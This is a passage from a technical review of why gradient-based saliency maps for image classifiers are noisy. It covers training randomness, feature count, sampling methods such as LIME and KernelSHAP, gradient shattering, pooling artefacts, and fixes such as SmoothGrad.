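Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ if aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ > 0, and 0 otherwise

and RectGrad replaces it with

Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ if aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > τ, and 0 otherwise

As in gradient × input, the product of a unit's activation and its gradient estimates how much the unit adds to the score. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The largest activation is a₁, which adds only 3, and the largest gradient belongs to a₄, which adds nothing. The largest product belongs to a₂, which adds 20.

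The threshold τ is a percentile of the products in each layer, so its value varies by layer. Changing the percentile between the 20th and 80th makes little difference, because most activations, and so most products, are zero. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles left the butterfly and nearby flowers, and thresholds above the 95th left mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for most comparisons.

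RectGrad's maps had less attribution on the background and lower total variation than the other methods' maps, even after Kim and colleagues thresholded the other maps to make them similarly sparse. RectGrad's maps also did better in deletion tests, though only slightly when the test removed the most important pixels.

The drawback is that RectGrad no longer computes the network's gradient. It blocks any unit with a small product, including units through which a change in the image would change the score. It reduces misplaced credit by discarding some of the sensitivity that the plain gradient measures correctly.

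### Noise from the randomness of training

The methods so far explain a single trained network. Training starts from random weights and shows the network its images in random order, so repeating it gives a different network. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) measured how much this changes the saliency maps.

They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 128 × 128 pixels. All 30 reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each image they then calculated every pixel's mean attribution μ and standard deviation σ over the 30 maps, and combined them into a signal-to-noise ratio:

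SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

A ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks (the noise) are larger than what the networks have in common (the signal). For the plain gradient the ratio was 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. The measurement was repeated with other networks and methods, including SHAP and Grad-CAM. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Grad-CAM weights a layer's channels by their average gradients and adds them up into one coarse map.

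| Mean SNR on Imagenette | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Adding SmoothGrad hardly helps, even though it makes maps look much cleaner. This suggests that most of the variation comes from broader differences between the networks rather than from gradients fluctuating around a particular image.

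Random starting weights cause only part of the noise. When Woerl and colleagues gave all the networks the same starting weights and varied only the random choices made during training, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so there was still more noise than signal. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, adding channels raised the ratio and adding layers lowered it. Introducing ReLUs or max pooling caused the largest drop.

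The proposed remedy is to average the maps of many networks. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks improve it about 5.5-fold and 50 about 7-fold. For the ResNet-18 gradient, 30 networks would raise it from 0.59 to about 3.2. The drawback is having to train 30 networks.

Whether this variation is an error depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a scientist who trains a network on tissue images to learn which visible features predict a patient's outcome. This scientist wants to learn about the tissue, so anything that depends on the random start is noise. Someone checking a network that a hospital already uses needs to know what that particular network relies on. If it relies on a label in the corner of the scan, its map should show this, even if 29 other networks would have ignored the label.

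Averaging the maps of the two networks that use different but always equal pixels gives each pixel half the credit. This describes the data fairly, since both pixels are equally informative, but it is wrong about both networks, because each uses only one of the pixels. Woerl and colleagues similarly write that variation between networks doesn't make a single network's map wrong, though the map is sometimes an incomplete account of the data.

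Recent work supports the view that equally accurate networks differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) separately and then together. On CIFAR-10, for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks of similar accuracy assigned different labels.

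Apicella and colleagues compared maps only where two networks chose the same label, counting how many top-scoring features the maps shared. On tables of measurements, varying the starting weights generally led to the least overlap. On images, the sources of randomness differed less in their effect, but the image networks also had a different design, so either the images or the design could explain the result. They recommend publishing an averaged map together with its spread across networks, so that the average doesn't hide disagreement.

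Coarser summaries seem to vary less. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their Grad-CAM attribution and compares the rankings of different models. The correlations stayed stable when the models were retrained from different random starts. This fits the high ratios for Grad-CAM in the table, although stable correlations don't guarantee that each map is stable.

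Training variation also occurs outside image networks. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found generally low agreement between the attributions of speech classifiers from separate training runs, even though the classifiers agreed on the vast majority of inputs. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict a car's actions from a description of the traffic around it. The study used 100 decision-tree models that performed within 2% of one another and 32 graph neural networks of similar quality. Explanations disagreed significantly within both groups, and Spieker and colleagues argue that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. The models had only about 40 features to rank, so equally good models can disagree about which features matter even without feature explosion.

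## How a larger number of features adds noise

More features increase these kinds of noise in at least four ways. Each feature's share of the score shrinks, the gradients sum to a larger total, higher scores arise by chance, and methods that rely on random sampling need more samples.

### A fixed score split among more pixels

If a method satisfies completeness, its attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. If that difference is 10, the average attribution per pixel is 10/50,176, or about 0.0002, in a 224 × 224 image. A 448 × 448 image has four times as many pixels, so the average falls to a quarter of that, 10/200,704, or about 0.00005.

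This dilution is harmless on its own because it only rescales the map. It becomes a problem when each attribution also contains an error that shrinks more slowly than the average share. For example, if the random error is 0.0002 per pixel at both image sizes, it equals the average share in the small image and is four times the average share in the large one.

Noise affects the total attribution of a region much less than it affects single pixels. An object that covers a tenth of the image and gets a tenth of the score has a total of 1 at either image size. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in that total is only 0.014 for the small image and 0.028 for the large one. A large map can therefore show roughly where the evidence is even when its individual pixel values are nearly useless.

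Positive and negative attributions can also grow without limit while their total stays fixed. For example, +100 and −90 add up to 10, as do +6 and +4.

### Gradients that add up to more

Research on adversarial vulnerability gives a reason to expect such growth in larger images. Adversarial vulnerability is the ease with which a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image makes a network misclassify it. If an attacker may change every pixel by at most ε, the best attack shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the network's error by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) studied how that sum depends on the number of inputs d.

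They start with a single output unit connected directly to all the pixels, o = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Before training, the weights are random, and the usual practice is to scale them so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. If the pixels have a typical size of 1 and the weights have variance v, the output has variance d × v. Keeping this at 1 requires v = 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. The gradient for each pixel is simply its weight, which gives

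Σ |∂o/∂xᵢ| ≈ d × (1/√d) = √d

For a greyscale image, this is the side length, 224 for 224 × 224 pixels and 448 for 448 × 448 (up to a constant factor close to 1). On an all-white image, where every pixel equals 1, each pixel's gradient × input attribution equals its weight. The absolute values of the attributions add up to roughly 224 or 448, but almost all of this cancels out, leaving a net total of around 1 in either direction.

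The theorem extends this to deep networks at initialisation, with any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, strided or not. Each pixel's gradient has a typical size proportional to 1/√d, and the sum of absolute gradients grows as √d. The proof assumes that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 2/(number of inputs to the unit). It also assumes that each ReLU blocks half its inputs regardless of the weights, and that all pixels have equivalent sets of paths to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks except at the borders.

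The gradient for a pixel is a sum over all the open paths from that pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are random, the cross terms in the squared gradient average out, leaving only the sum of the squared path contributions. A layer whose units have m inputs contributes a factor of 2/m to a path's expected square, and the ReLU's half chance of being open reduces this to 1/m. In a fully connected network with d input pixels and hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units, a pixel has n₁ × n₂ paths to an output, each with an expected square of 1/(d × n₁ × n₂). Their sum is 1/d, so the expected squared gradient at initialisation depends on the size of the image but not on the shape of the network.

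The theorem does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. Average pooling is also an exception because its fixed weights are smaller than the random ones, which dampens the gradients. In theory, each 2 × 2 average pooling halves them. Trained networks with average pooling were less vulnerable than those with strides or max pooling, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicts.

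Training changes the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the pattern persists after training. They enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The networks had the same number of parameters, and on larger images they spread out the filters to cover the same part of the scene. On test images, the sum of absolute gradients still grew in line with √d, which implies about an eightfold rise from the smallest images to the largest. Accuracy was the same at every size. The copied pixels contained no new information, so the growth can't come from extra evidence in the images. In a second experiment, the researchers shrank photographs from ImageNet instead of enlarging small ones, and found much the same dependence.

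Regularisation weakened the dependence of gradients on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on images altered to mislead them, and the stronger the alterations, the more slowly the gradients grew with image size. With strong enough alterations, the dependence disappeared, but accuracy started to fall around that point.

Noisy attributions are an inference from these results. The inference is safe for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing that a map could reveal. For a trained network, the experiments don't show whether a larger sum of gradients means that the network is more sensitive to the original picture or that the gradients of neighbouring copies have opposite signs and cancel. Cancelling gradients would look like speckle, and they would describe changes that never occur in the enlarged images, where the copies are always equal.

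They also measured the gradient of the training loss (the error that training minimises), whereas attribution maps normally use the gradient of a label's score. This may explain why the gradients on the training images shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, even without regularisation. The loss gradient is a sum of differences between the labels' score gradients, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong labels. It almost vanishes on a training image that the network classifies with near certainty, however large the score gradients are. The small loss gradients therefore don't show that attribution maps are clean for images the network has already seen.

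### Noise that wins by chance

People usually look at the top of the ranking, such as the brightest pixels or the ten highest-scoring channels. The more features there are, the higher the best of the irrelevant ones will score. Suppose D features have no importance and their scores Z₁, …, Z_D are noise drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[max Z]) ≤ E[e^(t·max Z)] ≤ Σ E[e^(tZᵢ)] = D · e^(t²σ²/2)

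The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln D)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln D)/σ, where it becomes

E[max Z] ≤ σ √(2 ln D)

The limit is 3.9σ for the 2,048 pooled features of ResNet-50 and 5.5σ for the 3.2 million activations in VGG-16's first layer. The actual averages are a little lower, about 3.4σ and 5.1σ. The limit rises by only 40% even though VGG-16's layer has 1,568 times as many features.

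The effect on a ranking is much larger. A relevant feature with a score of exactly 4σ will nearly always rank first among 2,048 noise scores, because the expected number above it is only 0.06. Among 3.2 million noise scores, about 100 will be higher, so the feature would probably be missing from a list of the top ten. Dilution may also shrink the relevant feature's own score as the number of features grows.

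Real scores need not follow a normal distribution. If very large values are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest score expected by chance is larger. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation has heavier tails, and its expected maximum is about 5.3σ for 2,048 features and 10.5σ for 3.2 million.

The limit above also holds for correlated scores, but their maximum is usually further below it because features that vary together provide fewer independent chances for a high score. If the noise in VGG-16's first layer came in groups of 16 identical scores, there would be only 200,704 separate draws and the limit would fall from 5.5σ to 4.9σ. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the limit would fall to 3.9σ, the same as for 2,048 independent scores. Some correlation is likely because neighbouring activations have overlapping receptive fields. But when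 neighbouring scores rise together, the highest scores produced by chance form a compact blob, which is easier to mistake for an object than a stray pixel is.

### Explanations from random samples

Some methods hide parts of the image at random instead of using gradients. They run the network on each altered copy and work out from the results which parts matter. They don't need access to the network's internals, but the number of runs depends on the number of features.

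LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the best-known attribution methods. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes its default steps for images. LIME divides the picture into d superpixels (patches of similar colour) and makes 1,000 copies in which each superpixel has an even chance of being replaced by its average colour. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its attribution, and the user usually sees the five highest.

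KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a similar fit. Computing them exactly takes about 2^d runs, one for every subset of features. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain that the Shapley values are also the coefficients of a linear model fitted to all those subsets, provided that a subset of s features has a weight proportional to

1 / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The coefficients must also add up to the difference between the full image's output and the baseline's, so completeness holds. KernelSHAP draws a random sample of subsets according to these weights and fits the model to the sample.

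KernelSHAP and LIME sample very different images. With 196 features, about 17% of KernelSHAP's subsets hide or keep just one feature. Most of LIME's copies hide about half the superpixels. With ten superpixels, about 1% of the copies hide at most a tenth of them, but with 50, only about one in 475 million does. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) compares 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and reports that as the number rises, the outputs vary less and the explanations become more "confused".

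Fitting a linear model requires at least about as many samples as features, because each run of the network gives one equation and each feature adds one unknown coefficient. If one run shows that two pixels together raise the score by 1, they could have contributed 0.5 each, or 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. A second run with only one of them present determines both contributions. With fewer runs than features, the data can't determine every coefficient. LIME's default fit, ridge regression, still returns a single answer because it penalises large coefficients, but the choice among the possible solutions depends on the penalty rather than the data. A penalty that favours coefficients of zero can work with fewer samples if only a few features matter.

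This is why running these methods on single pixels with their default settings isn't sensible. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. KernelSHAP's standard software package uses a default sample size of 2d + 2,048, where d is the number of features, according to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024).

| | 196 patches | 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|
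| Unknown coefficients | 196 | 50,176 |
| LIME's default number of runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP's default number of runs | 2,440 | 102,400 |
| KernelSHAP runs per coefficient | 12.4 | 2.0 |

KernelSHAP needs more samples for an accurate answer than for a unique one. Covert and Lee found that its error is almost entirely random variation, with a variance proportional to 1/n for n samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved the convergence rate they had conjectured. The typical error therefore falls as 1/√n, while the average feature's share falls as 1/d for d features. If the scatter around the linear fit stays about the same, the number of samples must grow as d² to keep the error at the same fraction of that share. Going from 196 patches to 50,176 pixels would take 256², or about 65,000, times as many samples.

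Better sampling reduces the constants. Covert and Lee pair each subset with its complement, so that every feature is present in exactly half the samples, which made the estimates converge significantly faster. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) choose the size of each subset uniformly at random. Their method has about half the error of the standard package's optimised KernelSHAP, and they prove that a number of runs proportional to d log d is sufficient. Ignoring constants, d log d is about 1,000 for the patches and 543,000 for the pixels. This is compatible with the d² estimate because the guarantee concerns the overall fit, which can be good even when features with tiny shares have large relative errors.

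Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a number of samples proportional to d⁷ is enough for LIME. They acknowledge that this gives poor control when d is large, and the real requirement is probably far lower. Still, sampling error is visible at ordinary settings. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution maps respond to a method's settings, reports that LIME's maps often change with the random seed alone, and also with the number of samples.

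Dilution in LIME can be much worse than an equal split. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a given shape is bright. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), because hiding one changes the output only when all the others are present, which is seldom the case. Each coefficient is about 0.5 with two superpixels but only 0.002 with ten, where the coefficients sum to about 0.02.

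RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) avoids the linear fit. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image I by N random masks Mᵢ, run the network f on each result, and average the masks, weighted by the network's outputs:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel and E[M] is the average value of the masks. A pixel scores highly if the network's output tends to be high when the pixel is visible. Each pixel has its own average, so RISE has no strict minimum number of samples. Masking pixels independently would still be a poor choice, because one pixel barely changes the output while the other 50,175 together change it a lot. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw masks on a 7 × 7 grid, enlarge them smoothly and shift them by a random amount, so each mask involves only 49 random choices.

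RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and reports that some maps still had background noise, partly from sampling. One source of this noise is the formula, which divides by a pixel's expected visibility rather than by how often it was actually visible. If a network gave the same output for every masked image, all pixels should score the same, but those that happened to be visible more often would score higher. With 8,000 simple on–off masks, these differences have a standard deviation of about 1% of the output.

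### Tests with planted irrelevant features

To measure misplaced attribution, researchers plant features that carry no information about the label. Yang (2019) built an early benchmark of this kind in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

In *ChaosMining* (2024), Shi, Kan and colleagues pasted 32 × 32 photographs from CIFAR-10 into 224 × 224 backgrounds, so only 2% of the pixels were relevant. The background was either random noise or a photograph of flowers, and the small picture was either always in the centre or in a different place each time. They took the 1,024 highest-scoring pixels of each lightly smoothed map, drew the smallest rectangle around them and measured its overlap with the true square (the shared area divided by the combined area). A rectangle covering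 the whole image would score 0.02. These are the results for ResNet-50, which classified between 82% and 88% of the images correctly:

| Background and position | Gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Hiding patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, centre | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Random noise, varying | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Flowers, centre | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
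| Flowers, varying | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The plain gradient did best whenever the position varied. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did worse on random backgrounds, probably because both depend on how far each pixel is from the baseline, which brings the background's random values into the map. A few pixels that rank near the top by chance can also lower the score sharply. If 1,023 of the top pixels lie in the central square and one lies in a corner of the image, the rectangle grows to 128 × 128 pixels and the overlap drops to about 0.06.

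Hiding patches did best when the planted picture was in the centre. Shi and colleagues divided the image into 49 square patches. If these cover the image evenly, each is 32 pixels wide and the central patch coincides exactly with the centred picture. When the picture was moved, it usually straddled several patches and the advantage disappeared. This is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that patches cope better with the structure of real photographs.

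A newer test counts the misplaced attribution directly. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained small networks on tables of 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise. The label depended on the others through a weighted sum, through curved functions or through products of features. The numbers below are the share of total absolute attribution that fell on the noise features, for correctly classified examples only:

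| | Weighted sum | Curved functions | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Equal attribution to every feature | 75% | 75% | 70% |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters each example's gradient through the directions in which gradients are consistently large across the training data, so it uses thousands of examples to explain one. LIME did well when the label was based on a weighted sum, but on the other two tasks it was only slightly better than giving every feature the same score.

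Some of this noise may not come from the attribution methods. Katakam's networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data but only about 84% on new data in the two harder tasks, so they had probably used the noise features to memorise some examples. If so, some attribution to those features would be correct. Shi and colleagues saw a related effect in tests on numerical data, which had 100 noise features by default. Adding noise features made the networks' predictions worse, and the attribution methods found the relevant features less reliably when the predictions were worse.

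Neither study shows how attribution quality changes with image size. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) come closer, but they used synthetic tables rather than images. They compared explanations from five methods with known correct ones and found that quality fell as the number of features rose, especially for LIME. Correlation between features affected quality more than the choice of method did. Exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features.

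## How depth and downsampling add noise

Attributions can become noisier even if the number of pixels stays the same. In a deep network, the gradient can change abruptly between similar images. Downsampling also leaves grid-like patterns in the gradient as it travels back to the pixels.

### How gradients shatter

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. They built untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours, an effect they call shattering.

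The random walk arises because each hidden unit switches on at its own threshold. When the input passes a threshold, the gradient gains or loses only one of 200 terms. In a deep network, a unit that switches on changes the input to every unit in the next layer, so many terms can change at once.

Counting paths shows how quickly noise builds up with depth. The gradient is a sum over the active paths from the input to the output. With random weights, different paths make uncorrelated contributions, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths active for both.

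Suppose there are L layers of N units. Each input activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, as if each unit flipped a coin for each input. Each input then has (N/2)^L active paths, and the two inputs share (N/4)^L of them. If the weights have variance 2/N, the product of the weights along a path has an expected square of (2/N)^L. This gives

variance of each gradient = (N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1

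correlation between the two gradients = (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L

With two layers of four units, for example, there are 16 paths. Each input activates four of them and the two inputs share one, so the correlation between their gradients is 1/4. With 24 layers, the correlation falls to about 6 in 100 million, although the gradients are as large as before.

The coin-flip assumption matched Balduzzi and colleagues' measurements, on average, in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's input to mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples. Without it, the share of units active for both inputs rose with depth, so the gradients should shatter more slowly than the formula 1/2^L predicts. The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, so the formula probably overstates how much its gradients shatter.

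Very similar images share more than half of their active units. If they share a fraction q in every layer, the same count gives a correlation of q^L between the gradients after L layers. When q is 99%, the correlation is 0.79 after 24 layers and 0.37 after 100. Depth can therefore turn a slight difference in each layer into a large difference in the gradient.

### Why shortcuts help

In a residual network, a path can bypass a layer through the shortcut, where no ReLU can block it. Each layer doubles the gradient's variance, with equal contributions from the shortcut and the layer itself. It multiplies the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by only 1½, because the inputs share half of the layer's active paths. The correlation after L layers is therefore (3/4)^L, which still falls to 0.001 by layer 24.

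Batch normalisation makes a much bigger difference. The signal on the shortcut accumulates from layer to layer, while batch normalisation keeps each new contribution at a fixed size. Layer l therefore multiplies the variance by only 1 + 1/l and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2l). Over many layers, the variance grows in proportion to L and the covariance in proportion to √L. Some networks also multiply each layer's output by a small factor β before adding it to the shortcut. For deep networks, this gives

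correlation ~ 1/(β√L)

For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1 (no shrinking). In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. The approximation is poor when β is small, and would give 1 instead of 0.7 for β = 0.1.

### What shattering can explain

The theorems cover fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, measuring how closely the gradients for batches of 256 images resembled random noise. The resemblance increased with depth, much faster in networks without shortcuts. They expect shattering to decrease during training but leave open by how much. Some instability remains after training, since Smilkov and colleagues saw a single pixel's gradient fluctuate in a trained network.

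Shattering explains instability more directly than it explains speckle, although papers on attribution, such as *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2022), often give it as the reason for noisy maps. The theorems compare the same derivative at different inputs, not the derivatives of neighbouring pixels in one image. The networks in the first experiment had only one input, so their attribution map was a single pixel and could not be speckled. A linear model's map can be speckled even though it is the same for every input.

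Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, offer a link between the two. They prove that, when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, sharp changes in a network's response lead to fine-grained variation across its gradient map. To test this, they rounded off the corner of the ReLU by different amounts and trained otherwise identical networks. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette at two image sizes, with ten random starts for each dataset setting. They measured the variation with

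expected frequency = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the strength of the pattern with frequency ω across the map. A low-frequency pattern changes slowly across the image, and a high-frequency one flickers from pixel to pixel. On all four datasets, the average expected frequency rose as the activation function approached the standard ReLU.

This is good evidence that some speckle in trained networks reflects how abruptly they respond to their inputs. The experiment varied the sharpness of the ReLU but kept the architecture the same, so it isn't evidence that deeper trained networks have more speckle.

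### Grids from strides and pooling

When a layer shrinks its input, the backward pass has to expand the gradient from a small grid to a larger one. For a convolution with a stride of 2, it inserts zeros between the gradients and spreads each gradient over the positions that the filter covered. Shu (2026) notes in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* that this can leave periodic patterns if the filter's weights fill the gaps unevenly.

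When a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 moves along a row of pixels with a stride of 2, it covers every other pixel once and the pixels in between twice. If every output has a gradient of 1, the row receives gradients of 1, 2, 1, 2, and so on. A filter with weights 1, 2, 1 would give every pixel a gradient of 2, but ordinary training doesn't favour weights that balance in this way. The shortcuts between ResNet-50's stages use 1 × 1 filters with a stride of 2, which return no gradient to three out of every four positions.

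*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which a 2 × 2 filter, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, moves over an image with a stride of 2. The filter's positions don't overlap, so it multiplies each pixel by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 at three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 at the fourth. With a stride of 1, the filter would multiply each pixel away from the border by all four weights, and the gradient there would be their sum, 2.

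The grid in this example is speckle, but it is also correct. Brightening a pixel that meets the −1 really does lower the output.

Max pooling creates a similar unevenness because it sends the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum. For a 2 × 2 block, max pooling turns a gradient g into g, 0, 0, 0, while average pooling gives each position g/4. Three quarters of the squared gradient from max pooling is variation within the block, compared with none from average pooling. Max pooling can also add instability, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂).

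### Whether max pooling is to blame

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the spatial frequencies of the gradient at each layer of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The high-frequency share jumped at each downsampling step. The same happened in untrained networks, so the cause is the architecture. Replacing max pooling (and, in ResNet-50, the strided convolutions) with average pooling greatly reduced the gradients' high-frequency content. In VGG-16, reducing the stride of max pooling from 2 to 1 also reduced it, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

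Grabska-Barwińska came to a nearly opposite conclusion after comparing the two networks layer by layer. She made a map from each layer by multiplying the activations by their gradients and summing over the channels. She then removed pixels from the image, starting with those with the lowest values in the map, until the network's prediction changed. As a control, she repeated this with maps from other images. These maps contain no information about the image being tested, so differences between layers in the control results show how much the maps' patterns themselves disrupt the network.

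In VGG-16, Grabska-Barwińska could remove about 10% of the image's signal with a control map from any layer. In ResNet-50, the amount varied widely and dipped in the layers just before each downsampling step, apart from the first. Unlike VGG-16, ResNet-50 uses max pooling only after its first layer and otherwise downsamples with strides. She suspects that strides without pooling cause the artefacts, and recommends max pooling for networks that people need to interpret. The best explanations came from averaging the maps from all layers in VGG-16, but from only the top two in ResNet-50.

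These findings are compatible if max pooling is worse than average pooling but better than a stride alone, since Muzellec and colleagues compared max pooling with average pooling, while Grabska-Barwińska compared it with strides. A plausible reason for this order is that channels have their maxima in different places, so adding up the channels in a map tends to fill the gaps that max pooling leaves. If 512 channels each sent one unit to a random position in a 2 × 2 block, every position would receive about 128 units, give or take 10. A 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2 skips the same positions in every channel, so one position would receive all 512 units.

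Neither study is conclusive. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also differ in depth, shortcuts and batch normalisation, any of which could affect Grabska-Barwińska's comparison. Muzellec and colleagues ran a better test by changing the pooling within each network, but their ResNet result may not be about max pooling. They used ResNet50V2. In the Keras software library's version of that network, the "max pooling" between stages has a 1 × 1 window and a stride of 2, so it just keeps every other value. If they used that version, only their VGG-16 result is evidence against max pooling.

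### Repairing the backward pass

Several methods are meant to make the attribution map less noisy without reducing the number of features. They differ mainly in their assumptions about what the noise is.

Herdt and colleagues assume that it is the grid left by strided convolutions. They tried three ways of removing it from maps of a network's hidden layers:

- The trained replacement swaps each strided convolution for two ordinary ones with a smooth shrinking step between them, and trains these to reproduce the original output.
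- The backward fix leaves the network's predictions alone. At each strided convolution, it averages the returning gradient with copies of itself shifted by one pixel down, across and diagonally.
- The forward fix averages the convolution's output over four shifted copies of its input, which changes the network's predictions as well as its gradients.

They left the first strided convolution in each network unchanged. They measured faithfulness with insertion and deletion tests. Deletion removes the pixels with the highest attributions first and tracks how quickly the label's probability falls, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds the same pixels to a blurred image, and a higher score is better.

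| | Trained replacement | Backward fix | Forward fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, gradient maps | −12.6% | −19.5% | −21.8% |
| Total variation, DeepLIFT maps | −10.5% | −13.9% | −17.2% |
| Accuracy of ResNet-34 (originally 73.29%) | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (originally 76.15%) | 76.05% | 76.15% | 73.00% |
| Insertion score, DeepLIFT | +2.1% | +0.8% | −7.0% |
| Deletion score, DeepLIFT (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

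The figures for total variation are averages over four networks, and those for insertion and deletion are averages over three. All three methods made the maps smoother, but at least 78% of the total variation remained, so the grid accounts for only part of it. (Some of the rest is presumably real detail.)

Deletion scores got worse with every method. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may depend on some pixels more than others because of the strides, in which case the smoother maps hide a true property of the network. They recommend trying the backward fix first, because it needs no training, and training a replacement only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful.

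### Averaging over noisy images

SmoothGrad assumes that the noise consists of fluctuations in the gradient around the image, which cancel out over many nearby images. Its formula is

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

where M is the gradient map and each εᵢ adds independent random noise to every pixel. Since the sampling error falls as 1/√n, 50 copies reduce it to 14% of the gradient's variation from copy to copy. Smilkov and colleagues found by eye that a σ of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values works well. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and doing both gave the best results.

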